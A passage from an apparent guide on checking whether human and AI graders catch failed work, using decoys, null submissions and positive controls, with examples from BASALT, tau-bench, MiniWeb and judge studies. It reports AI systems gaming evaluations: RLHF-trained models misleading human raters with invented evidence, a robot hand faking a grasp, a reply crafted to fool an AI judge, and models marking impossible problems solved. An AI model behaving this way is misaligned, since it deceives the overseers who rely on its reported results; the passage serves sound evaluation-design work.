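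Kumar and colleagues found a large effect across 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing document. A better grader is therefore unlikely to make a decoy with a hidden defect a fair test.

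Extra material can also make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge checking news summaries against the original article wrongly flagged 31% of sound sentences. When it also had a correct summary for reference, it flagged 70%, probably because it treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. References helped on questions with a single right answer. A Minecraft pen can be built correctly in many ways, so giving a grader a picture of an example pen could also make it worse, although the study tested only text.

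The evidence can be short. When the judge was given only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues wrote down in advance met their numerical targets, so their exact figures may not transfer to other tasks. The benefit of giving the judge the source document was more consistent and appeared in all 11 data sets that supplied the claims.

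For video, the tester has to check the frames that reach the grader. Suppose an AI grader gets 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute recording, or one every 7.5 seconds. If the player takes five seconds to lead a cow out of a villager's pen, the theft will fall between two frames about a third of the time. Sending more frames often means shrinking them, which can also hide the defect. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a judge using GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 screenshots and 86.6% with 192 much smaller ones, at about the same cost.

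To check that the defect is visible, the tester can show those exact frames to someone who doesn't know about the decoy and ask how many animals are in the pen. If they answer "none", the defect is visible. If they can't tell, the tester should record the ending again. A grader that overlooks a visible defect has failed a fair test, even if it had a lot of other material to look through.

Sometimes the evidence a grader normally receives can't reveal the defect. In the Sunday-hours example, a grader who receives the two-page report without the workbook can't discover that the comparison sheet is missing. A pass from this grader doesn't prove the analysis exists, and the tester can know that without running a decoy. The tester should report a gap in the evidence rather than an error of judgement.

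### Removing accidental giveaways

A grader can also reject a decoy for a reason unrelated to its target defect. Suppose a tester makes ten waterfall decoys by cutting successful recordings short. Every decoy stops while the player is still walking, and every success ends with the player standing still. A grader could reject all ten decoys because they end abruptly, without checking for a waterfall. A grader can also recognize a decoy by its unusual length, video quality or writing style.

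The best way to make a decoy a fair test is to use a *matched pair*, a decoy and a success that differ only in the target defect. For example, two endings can be recorded from one saved game in which the pen is already built. The endings also need to match in length and style. If the player in one leads two cows inside and shuts the gate, the player in the other should walk around the village for about as long, then shut the gate on an empty pen. Both recordings should end with the same look over the fence.

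Wang and colleagues made some of their failed runs in a similar way. They took an agent's best work and changed a little of the text it had written, aiming to introduce one fault at a time and leaving the record of its software use intact. When pairing good and bad runs, they also accounted for each run's length and its share of software output. Otherwise, a judge might have done well just by preferring longer runs.

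A tester can look for giveaways by sorting all the recordings by features that shouldn't matter, such as length. If a simple rule like "reject anything under 90 seconds" separates the decoys from the successes, some of the recordings need replacing. The tester can also cover the pen in each video and ask someone to pick out the decoys. That person should do no better than chance.

### Adding successes that look unusual

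Matched successes expose a grader that rejects everything, but they may not expose one that accepts only typical-looking work, because a matched success can itself look typical, like a rectangular pen with two cows in plain view. The tester should therefore add some valid successes that lack the usual surface cues. These could include an L-shaped pen with two rabbits in it and the gate at the back, or a video in which the player happens to find a cave within ten seconds. For the Sunday-hours report, a plain document with a valid comparison and no charts would be enough.

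Kumar and colleagues describe an automated checker that shows why a test needs to include real successes. The checker used a small model that decides whether one text supports another. On 200 pairs of summaries, it flagged 96% of the summaries with invented content, but it also flagged 92% of the correct ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* provides further evidence that catching failures isn't enough. It tested whether 30 combinations of judging method and language model ranked phone agents in the right order. A judge's precision (how often its passes were correct) had no correlation with how well it ranked the agents, but a score that also penalised rejecting real successes had a correlation of 0.90.

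Unusual successes need the same confirmation as decoys. If the gate on the L-shaped pen doesn't open, a grader is right to reject the pen.

### Knowing how hard the decoy is

Because a set made up mostly of crude decoys flatters a grader, the tester needs to know each decoy's difficulty to interpret the result.

One way to estimate difficulty is to show the decoy to people who won't take part in the main test. If nearly everyone notices the defect in one viewing, the decoy is crude. If only a few do, it is a near miss. If nobody finds it even with unlimited time, the defect probably isn't visible enough. Wang and colleagues instead used their panels' scores, calling a pair of runs hard if the median scores differed by one point on a five-point scale and easy if the gap was wider. With either method, the estimate shouldn't come from the grader under test, because decoys would then be rated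 hard just because that grader missed them.

An experiment on judging chatbots offers a loose analogy for how decoy quality can change a result. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, wanted to detect when a chatbot had really fulfilled a request it was meant to refuse. Their method, the semantic reconstruction game, has four steps:

1. A language model reads only the chatbot's response and works out what request it would answer.
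2. The model writes five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different.
3. For each decoy, the model sees the original request alongside the reconstruction and the decoy, in random order. It picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
4. If the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons, the response counts as having fulfilled the request.

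Davis and colleagues then damaged the decoys by replacing 10%, 20% or 40% of their words with words from unrelated decoys. The method generally caught more of the responses that had fulfilled a request, but it raised more false alarms on two of the three data sets. The largest change was on the HarmBench data set, where replacing 40% of the words increased the share caught by the Ministral model from 38.6% to 53.0% and its false alarms from 4.8% to 6.7%. On the third data set, made up of responses that are easy to misjudge, false alarms stayed below 3% throughout. Davis and colleagues ran each damaged version only once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

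These decoys are wrong options in a matching test inside the grader, not failed work submitted to it. Replacing words at random also makes a request less coherent, which isn't the same as making a failure more obvious. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a grader's score would change with cruder pens or houses, but it gives some reason to expect that results depend on the quality of the decoys as well as on the grader.

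In both settings, a decoy can be too close to what it imitates. Davis and colleagues found that when the model wrote decoys without seeing the reconstruction, one of them was often nearly identical to it and therefore useless. A decoy submission that barely misses the goal has a similar problem, because informed people may reasonably call it a success.

### Acceptance checklist

A decoy is ready when the tester can answer yes to all of these questions:

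- Does a source that the grader doesn't use confirm the failure?
- Do people who know the task agree that only a fail would be reasonable?
- Can someone who doesn't know the target defect see it in the exact evidence the grader will get?
- Is there a matched success with similar length, quality and style?
- Does the wider set include confirmed successes that look unusual?
- Is there an estimate of the decoy's difficulty that doesn't depend on the grader under test?

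## Testing human graders

Human graders do sometimes approve failures that look like successes. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball from people's choices between short video clips. Instead, the hand hovered between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The original clips might not have made fair decoys, though, because even a careful evaluator may have been unable to see the gap from that angle.

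Medical researchers have run fairer tests by planting errors in manuscripts and sending them to peer reviewers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. These figures aren't acceptance rates, since a reviewer who finds three errors may still reject the paper. But they show that experts can overlook most of a paper's flaws even when they have the full text.

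Training a model to win human approval can also make its failures harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or programming problem. They compared answers from before and after this training. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained models sometimes invented supporting evidence, or wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. A grader who rejects every decoy today could therefore still accept failed work from an agent later trained on that grader's verdicts.

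### What BASALT's judges did

BASALT's organisers published unusually full records of how people judged the agents. In the 2022 competition, 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, made the 3,049 comparisons. Milani and colleagues admitted only workers who had completed at least 10,000 jobs, with 99% of their work accepted, and who passed a short quiz about Minecraft. Both videos in a comparison started from the same point in the game. The judge answered the form's specific questions, then chose the better player or a draw and explained the choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers threw out another 417 answers as low quality, for example because the explanation was a duplicate or unrelated to the videos.

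These checks select people who know the game and make some effort, but they don't test whether a judge would notice an empty pen. Some judges may also have skipped parts of the videos. On the house task, judges spent an average of six and a quarter minutes on each comparison, including filling in the form, while the people who recorded demonstrations took slightly longer than that to build a single house. However, some agents' videos may have been short, and judges may have sped them up.

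The organisers did include some players whose ability they already knew: two expert humans and an agent that acted at random. The average competitor's final rating was near zero. The random agent scored -1.35, the organisers' baseline agent, which imitated human recordings, scored -0.32, and the winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73. The two humans scored 2.17 and 2.43. Milani and colleagues recommend checking that the random agent scores low, which is useful because judges who clicked carelessly would have pushed all the ratings closer together.

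Checking that judges rank expert humans above a random agent is a weaker test than using a decoy. The random agent usually has neither the animals nor the fence, while the expert humans usually have both, so a judge who looks only for a fence would rank these players in the same order as a judge who looks for animals. The two judges would rate an empty pen differently because it has a fence but no animals.

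The form's specific questions were more informative than the overall ratings. GoUp's agent came close to the humans on whether it made a waterfall, and would have looked almost human if the form had asked only that. But judges thought it did worse than the humans on every other question, including those about the location and the picture.

### Why winning a comparison isn't passing

A judge who has to choose between two failed attempts will often pick one of them. Milani and colleagues quote a judge on the waterfall task who preferred a player that "didn't finish the tasks" but at least knew how to move around. The choice was reasonable, since the other player couldn't get up the side of a mountain, but the preferred player had still failed the task.

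A decoy can do very well under this system. On the pen task, the best agent's rating was only 0.28, while both humans scored about 2.5. A tidy, empty pen might have beaten every agent in the competition without any judge making a mistake. The tester therefore has to decide in advance what a sound judge would say about each pairing:

| Video shown beside the empty pen | Which one a sound judge prefers | Does the empty pen pass? |
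|---|---|---|
| The same pen with two cows in it | The pen with cows | No |
| Two cows inside a fence that still has one side open when time runs out | Either one, or a draw | No |
| A player who stands still | The empty pen | No |

The unfinished fence is an honest partial attempt because it visibly falls short. Some judges will give more credit for the finished fence and others for the cows. Unless the instructions say how to rank partial attempts, the tester shouldn't count any choice here as an error. The judge's explanation can still reveal a mistake. A judge who prefers the empty pen "because the player completed the task" has fallen for the decoy, even though the choice is defensible.

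Draws are harder to interpret, because a draw could mean that both players succeeded, that both failed or that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Milani and colleagues report that judges called a draw in 80% of comparisons in 2021. In 2022 the rate ranged from 27% for the cave task to 44% for the pen task. Agents improved between the two years, which may explain part of the fall, but the organisers also switched from a small group of contractors to crowdworkers, who may have been less willing to call a draw. Pairing a decoy with its matched success would help, because a draw between those two is a mistake.

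The simplest solution is to ask separately about each video whether the player completed the task. The tester should get the first answer before the judge sees a second video. When the two pens are side by side and only one has cows, the judge can more easily notice that the other has none, and so could spot a defect that they would miss in normal grading. If the real grading consists only of comparisons, the tester can still compare the decoy with its matched success, but the result will apply only to comparisons.

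### Why graders miss rare failures

People are more likely to miss things they rarely come across. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained staff miss rare targets too.

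*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes the closest thing to a decoy test in ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old breast scans, half of them showing a cancer that doctors had since confirmed, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They added the scans slowly enough that the share of all scans that showed cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months after the last of these scans, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers.

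In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Those seven were evidently visible, so poor images don't explain why they were missed. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but they would have expected the radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

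Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things doesn't consistently change. The average shift in how much evidence people wanted was large, though it may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts.

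In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute misses to drifting attention. A grader who wants more evidence may see that a pen looks empty and assume the animals are out of view, while a grader whose mind has wandered may not look into the pen at all.

Graders are looking for failures. They will probably become too trusting if nearly every agent succeeds, and they may become too suspicious and reject real successes if nearly every agent fails. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, supports this. Participants made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total.

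Particular kinds of failure can also be rare, which may make graders more likely to miss them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, graders who often see empty pens might catch them reliably but miss the one pen in a thousand that contains stolen cows.

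Most of these studies asked people to find an object in a still image. Grading a two-minute video against a list of questions is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. Graders who do well on a set that is half decoys may still do worse in normal work.

### How planted cases change the graders

Adding decoys makes failures more common, so the test can improve the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and told people afterwards where it was. People then missed fewer Ts in the ordinary displays.

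When people had to look for either a T or an O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. A further experiment suggested that the extra displays helped by making the letter seem common, not by giving feedback. In a decoy test, graders who see 50 empty pens could learn to look for animals without getting better at noticing stolen ones. The tester should therefore use several target defects and repeat each one sparingly.

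Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the newly trained airport screeners found more banned objects when a set contained many of them, and that the improvement continued after the objects became rare again. Because the effect can last, a tester who wants to run both a sparse test and a concentrated one should run the sparse one first, as Evans and colleagues did.

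Graders should get feedback during a decoy test only if they also get it in their normal work. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

### Running the test

A decoy test for human graders can follow these steps:

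1. Recruit the people who will grade the real agents, or others from the same source with the same qualifications and pay. Leave out anyone who helped to build or check the decoys.
2. Give them the normal instructions and form, with no extra hints about what to look for.
3. Mix the decoys, the successes and the real agents' videos in random order, with the same style of file name. Show each grader only one video from each matched pair.
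4. Keep decoys to a small share at first, such as one video in 20, and keep the sessions as long as usual.
5. Ask for a pass or fail on each video, with a short reason.
6. Afterwards, give some of the graders a concentrated set in which half the videos are decoys.
7. Leave the verdicts on decoys out of the agents' scores, and tell the graders what the test involved.

If graders pass the empty pen in both rounds, they probably don't know that they should check for animals, or they don't think it matters. If they pass it only in the first round, they can catch the failure but don't do so reliably in normal conditions. The tester should use different graders or different decoys in the second round if graders might remember the first.

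The right share of decoys depends on how often the real agents produce convincing failures. If that rate is unknown, one in 20 is a reasonable guess. A smaller share is more realistic for a good agent but makes the test slow. At one in 20, graders must give 2,000 verdicts to produce 100 on decoys. BASALT paid $3.75 per comparison. At that rate, 2,000 verdicts would cost $7,500, though judging single videos should be cheaper. Most of that money would pay for grading real agents, which the tester needs anyway.

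A small share also means that each grader sees few decoys. In BASALT, only about ten workers submitted more than 100 answers each. At one decoy in 20, only those workers would have seen five or more. So few decoys per grader may be enough to assess the whole group, if the decoys are spread across it, but not to assess individuals. Evans and colleagues assessed their 14 radiologists as a group because they couldn't control who read which planted scan. Each radiologist saw about eight planted scans on average.

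The order of the questions matters too. BASALT's judges answered the specific questions before making their overall choice, and they had been told that the questions might help them decide. A decoy test with the same form would measure the judges and the form together, which is appropriate if graders will always have the form. To measure the form's effect, the tester can have half the graders give their verdict first. If those graders pass more empty pens, the questions are probably prompting the others to look for animals.

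The tester also needs to know whether graders recognised the decoys as decoys. Many airports face the same problem with threat image projection, a system that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and sometimes it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

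Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the added threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They trust the scores more for comparing screeners with each other. Likewise, decoys that look slightly wrong can probably show which graders are more careful, but they are likely to overstate how careful all of them are. At the end of the test, before explaining it, the tester should ask graders whether any videos seemed planted. None of the radiologists in the hospital study reported recognising a planted scan.

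### What to tell the graders

A decoy test involves some deception, because graders assume they are looking at real work. Telling them which videos are decoys would make the test pointless, but there are several ways to be partly open with them.

An ethics board approved the hospital study, and the radiologists gave written consent to take part, but they didn't know which scans the researchers had planted. The planted scans had invented names and record numbers. A radiologist who tried to file a final report of an abnormality in one learned then that the case was a test, which kept the fictitious patients out of the hospital's official results.

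Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, told their participants much more. They were testing a possible screening method in which radiologists would see many extra images with known tumours, and they reasoned that a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists about this. Participants in the laboratory version therefore knew that the researchers had added images to make targets more common, from 4% of the total to 44%. They found more of the real targets, but they also appeared to raise more false alarms. The results are uncertain because only 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment. A decoy test could have the same effect if graders know that a large share of the videos are decoys. They might reject more decoys only because they are rejecting more of everything, in which case the tester would see them reject more real successes too.

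Even a general warning about being tested may make graders more careful than usual. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that people missed somewhat fewer targets when they were being filmed.

The best compromise is probably to tell graders at the start of the job that their videos will always include some checks, without saying which ones or what is wrong with them. If checks are a permanent part of the work, test conditions are the same as normal conditions. Airport screeners already work this way. They know the system adds threats to their images, and it notifies them when they have found one.

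The tester should also decide beforehand what happens to a grader who accepts a decoy. Under European rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum score on the added threats must take more training and pass a test before they return to work. That might be reasonable for trained staff with a long record of results, but it would be unfair to a crowdworker who has seen five decoys. Refusing to pay would be worse, because websites such as Mechanical Turk keep a record of rejected work. BASALT required workers to have a 99% acceptance rate, so a few rejections could disqualify someone from similar jobs.

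Testers should pay graders for the time they spend on decoys and let them withdraw their verdicts after learning about the test. An unpaid peer reviewer may spend an evening on a manuscript that nobody intends to publish, so testers should ask unpaid graders for consent first, even if those graders then read more carefully than they normally would.

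## Testing automated graders

Milani and colleagues counted successes among the human recordings in BASALT's data with a very simple automated grader, a rule that passes any episode the player ended by hand. It passes even the cave recording that lasts less than two seconds. The table shows how the rule would score four recordings of the cave task.

| Recording | Correct verdict | The rule's verdict |
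|---|---|---|
| The player stands still until time runs out | Fail | Fail |
| The player quits at once | Fail | Pass |
| The player stops on the grass outside a cave and ends the episode | Fail | Pass |
| The player walks into a cave and ends the episode | Pass | Pass |

The first two recordings are both null submissions, but only one exposes the problem. A tester who tried only the recording of the player standing still would have thought the rule was sound. The rule would also accept all twelve decoys for the BASALT tasks, as long as the player ended each episode by hand.

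The rule works reasonably well for Milani and colleagues, who were counting recordings made by people who knew the task and mostly stopped when they had finished it. An agent doesn't have that habit, and if developers trained one on the rule's results, it would probably learn to quit immediately.

Automated graders are easier to test than people. The tester can run the same decoy a hundred times, needs nobody's consent, and doesn't have to hide the decoys among real work, as long as the grader starts afresh on each output. But an automated grader has many settings, and a small change to one can change the verdicts.

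### The protocol

1. Freeze the grader configuration and write it down.
2. Run several different null submissions. If the grader passes any of them, stop and find out why.
3. Run the decoys, each in a separate conversation, so that the grader can't compare a decoy with its matched success.
4. Run the positive controls in the same way, including the successes that look unusual.
5. Repeat everything several times. If the grader compares two outputs, run each pair in both orders.
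6. Save every reply in full along with its verdict, and record missing verdicts separately.

The null submissions come first because they take almost no effort, and if a grader passes them, it has a fault that would make the later results hard to interpret.

### Freezing the configuration

The *grader configuration* is everything that determines how an automated grader behaves. It includes the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric and the evidence the grader receives. It also includes the decoding settings, which control how random the model's replies are, and the parser, the code that turns a reply into a pass or a fail. Changing any of these produces a different grader, and earlier test results may not apply to it.

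Changing only the model can make a strict grader lenient. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* includes a judging method from SPA-Bench, a set of phone tasks. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the method passed 98% of the successes but also about 40% of the failures. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 79% of the successes and 8% of the failures.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, found a similar difference between two newer models. They gave AI agents 75 requests taken from researchers' real projects, and an AI judge marked the results against checklists of yes-or-no items. When a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model marked the same 9,874 items, they agreed on 93% of them. But the Qwen model passed 648 of the 1,764 items the DeepSeek model failed, and failed only 67 that the DeepSeek model passed. Nobody has compared these verdicts with human ones,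 so it isn't clear which model was right. Either way, a tester who has seen one model reject a decoy can't assume the other would.

The rubric matters just as much. Lin and colleagues calculated three agents' success rates twice, using the same work and the same verdicts from the judge on each checklist item. When they counted only the items about the requested files and general professional standards, all three agents succeeded about 69% of the time. Adding requirements from earlier in the conversation and from the project's existing files lowered the rates to between 28% and 40%. A tester who shortens a rubric to save money may therefore remove the only item that would have caught a decoy.

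Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the tester should record the date of each run and the most specific version label available. Rerunning a few decoys occasionally is also worthwhile, even if nothing seems to have changed.

The parser is easy to overlook. Suppose the prompt asks for PASS or FAIL, and the parser searches the reply for the word PASS. If the model writes that the pen is empty and so can't get a PASS, the parser records a pass, even though the model caught the decoy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a checklist for people who build tests for AI agents, which includes checking that any grader that searches for text can handle words like "not".

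A model can also report success on a problem that its own reply shows is impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave language models engineering problems, some of them impossible, such as one about a steel beam under 30% more load than it could carry before collapsing. The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang examined 74 replies in which three models had wrongly marked an impossible problem "solved". In 27 of them, the model had stated that the load or speed was beyond the limit, or had given a limit below it.

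These models were solving problems, not grading, but a grader could make the same mistake by describing an empty pen and then passing the video. The saved reply would show whether the grader missed the empty pen or noticed it and passed the video anyway.

Testers need a separate rule for missing verdicts. In the same experiment, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams, accepted 2 and gave no answer for the other 15, mostly because it reached a 45-minute time limit. Yang and Wang counted the missing answers as misses. If they had counted them as rejections, the model would have scored 18 out of 20. A tester should also check what the real grading system does when the grader returns nothing, because some software may pass a submission if the grader doesn't object.

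### Running null submissions

The best-known failure of this kind comes from tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents on tasks for an airline and a shop. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that only returned empty replies. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

This happened because 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. In one, a customer wants to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. A good agent looks up the rules and declines. The grader checks that the airline's database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that never reads the customer's message also passes. Among the shop tasks, 6% are also deliberately impossible.

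Zhu and colleagues found a second fault in tau-bench that an empty reply wouldn't reveal. On a few tasks, the grader passes any reply that contains specific text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. Testers should therefore include a submission that gives every possible answer as well as an empty one.

Zhu and colleagues don't report a fix for either fault. Anyone planning to use tau-bench can check their copy for both by running one agent that does nothing and another that prints the whole database.

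AI judges can make the same mistake. WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A" because the information doesn't exist. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's AI judge accepted an empty reply to these questions.

For some tasks, the tester can run the grader before the agent has done anything. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, 2026) built MiniWeb, a collection of 65 small websites for training and testing agents. They generated training examples automatically and kept only those where the checking program returned a fail at the start and a pass at the end. Without the first condition, an agent could get credit for something that was already true.

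Minecraft villages often contain animal pens from the start of the game. A grading program that looks for a closed fence with two cows inside, near a house, might therefore mark the pen-building task as complete before the player has moved. Running the program on the untouched world would reveal the problem.

Agents that only produce text need another kind of null submission, because they can claim to have finished without doing any work. Pham-Dinh and colleagues asked the people writing checks for MiniWeb's main tasks to try each check on an empty recording and on an answer given without any action. In the Sunday-hours example, such an answer would be a one-line message saying that every shop should adopt the longer hours.

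A null submission can also contain text written to manipulate the grader. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gave every question the same irrelevant reply, worded to confuse the AI judge. The null model reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular chatbot test. The reply is an attack on the grader rather than a decoy, since nobody who read it would mistake it for good work.

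### Why a clean null test isn't enough

A grader can grade null submissions perfectly and still be poor at telling good work from bad. Suppose a tester gives an AI judge 100 pairs of identical answers and asks which is better in each pair. The correct reply is always "tie", and the judge gets all 100 right.

A judge that declares a tie between equally good answers may have compared them carefully, but it would get the same score by declaring a tie whenever it was unsure, or every time. A judge that overuses ties will often fail to pick the better answer when the tester gives it pairs that differ in quality.

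Null submissions have the same limit for pass/fail graders, because a grader that fails everything gets a perfect score on them.

### Running the decoys

Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran null submissions, near misses and positive controls on both of MiniWeb's graders. One is a set of programs that check the requests each website received. The other is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gets the same requests along with screenshots and a rubric.

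The decoys were made from 183 recordings of people completing the tasks. Each recording yielded an empty episode and a near miss, which stopped just before the last required step and gave no answer. Both graders rejected every empty episode, and each accepted 6 of the 182 near misses tested, or 3.3%.

Across all the cases, the programs were right 98.9% of the time and the AI judge 98.2%. Easy cases inflate these figures. A third of the cases were empty episodes, which are easy to reject. The programs were also certain to pass the recordings of successes, because Pham-Dinh and colleagues had already thrown out any that the programs rejected. All six of the programs' errors were therefore on near misses, which Pham-Dinh and colleagues call the informative part of the test.

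Even the near misses are fairly crude as decoys, because a recording that stops early and gives no answer often looks unfinished. One of MiniWeb's agents unintentionally produced a better decoy. Its task was to search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to four stars and open the page of a particular café. It opened the right café but never set the rating. The final screen looks nearly the same as it would for a success, and the defect a grader should catch is a rating filter still set to "Any".

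Decoys can also test graders that are programs, and the tester can often find the surface cue by reading the grader's code. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent adds a command that makes the site's database pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The original grader searched the database's log for the command's name, SLEEP, but the name can appear there without the command running. Zhu and colleagues found that this check overstated agents' performance by 32.5%, and they corrected the check.

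Zhu and colleagues also examined KernelBench, a test in which agents write small programs for graphics chips. Its grader ran each program on random numbers but always arranged them in the same shape, so a program that breaks on other shapes could pass. They estimate that this inflated the success rate by about 31 percentage points. A decoy for this grader would be a program that works only on the shape the grader uses.

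Before releasing a task in ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues have the AI judge score an empty delivery and a decoy, fabricated to look complete but containing false content. The empty delivery should score near zero, and the decoy should score clearly below the work of real agents. They also have the judge score the original agent's output, to check that the judge cites real evidence. The original work often fell short of what the researcher wanted, so it doesn't serve as a positive control.

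The paper describes the scores Lin and colleagues expect but doesn't report the scores the judge gave. Their standard for the fabricated delivery is also rather loose. A fabrication can satisfy some checklist items, such as putting a file in the right folder, and fail others, so it might score well below real work even if the judge believed half of its false claims. It would be more useful to list the items the fabrication was built to fail and report how many of them the judge passed.

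For text, the idea goes back at least to 2023, when *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The wrong answer may have attractive qualities, such as a more engaging tone, that could mislead an AI judge.

### Changing the answer key instead of the output

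If a grader compares outputs with a correct answer, the tester can replace that answer with a wrong one and leave the outputs unchanged. If the grader still reports a match, it must be responding to something other than the answer it was given.

Yang and Wang tested one of their own scoring rules by giving it false limits. The rule was a program meant to find replies in which a model stated that the load or speed was beyond the limit. It looked for a number close to the true limit, attached to a term such as "collapse load", with a statement nearby that the design exceeded it. Engineering replies contain many numbers, so some matches might have been coincidences. Yang and Wang therefore replaced the true limit with a value 2% or 5% away from it and ran the program again. It found no statements that the design exceeded the false limit, and only one match in a looser category.

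This is good evidence against coincidence, but not evidence that the program read the replies correctly. To check that, Yang and Wang had a model from another company read a sample without access to the program's results. It also classified all 38 replies in the main category as stating the violation. However, only 32 of the limits it quoted (84%) met a numerical standard set in advance. Yang and Wang had required 85%, so they describe the support as partial.

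In the Sunday-hours example, a grader might have a note saying that sales at the trial shops rose 6% more than at the others. The tester can change the note to 9% and submit the honest report again. If the grader still marks the report as matching the note, it isn't comparing the figures. A more encouraging result is that the grader works out the answer from the data and flags the note as wrong.

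### Running the positive controls

The *success acceptance rate* is the share of positive controls that the grader passes. A study of AI graders for robots shows that results on decoys can be badly misleading without this rate.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 graders on 2,197 attempts by robot arms to do things like stack objects or insert a peg. The attempts came from 14 public collections. One collection consists of 30 kitchen tasks that researchers scripted to fail, which makes it similar to a set of decoys. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained specifically to analyse robot failures, recognised all 30 failures, while RoboReward-8B, a model trained to score robots' attempts, recognised none.

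Testing on the scripted failures alone would have favoured RoboFAC-7B. In another collection, with 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. Across the collections that contained both outcomes, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing. RoboReward-8B, which had missed every scripted failure, averaged 0.62.

RoboFAC-7B's developers reported an accuracy of 80.6%. In their test, 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues show that the model's results on their balanced set, if reweighted to the same proportion of failures, would give roughly the published accuracy.

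Positive controls can also start failing after the test is built. OSWorld tests agents on computer tasks, and its grader for web-browsing tasks checks for particular elements on real web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 such tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which made the test understate one agent's success rate on these tasks by 28 percentage points. Running a known success through the grader every month or so would catch such breakage.

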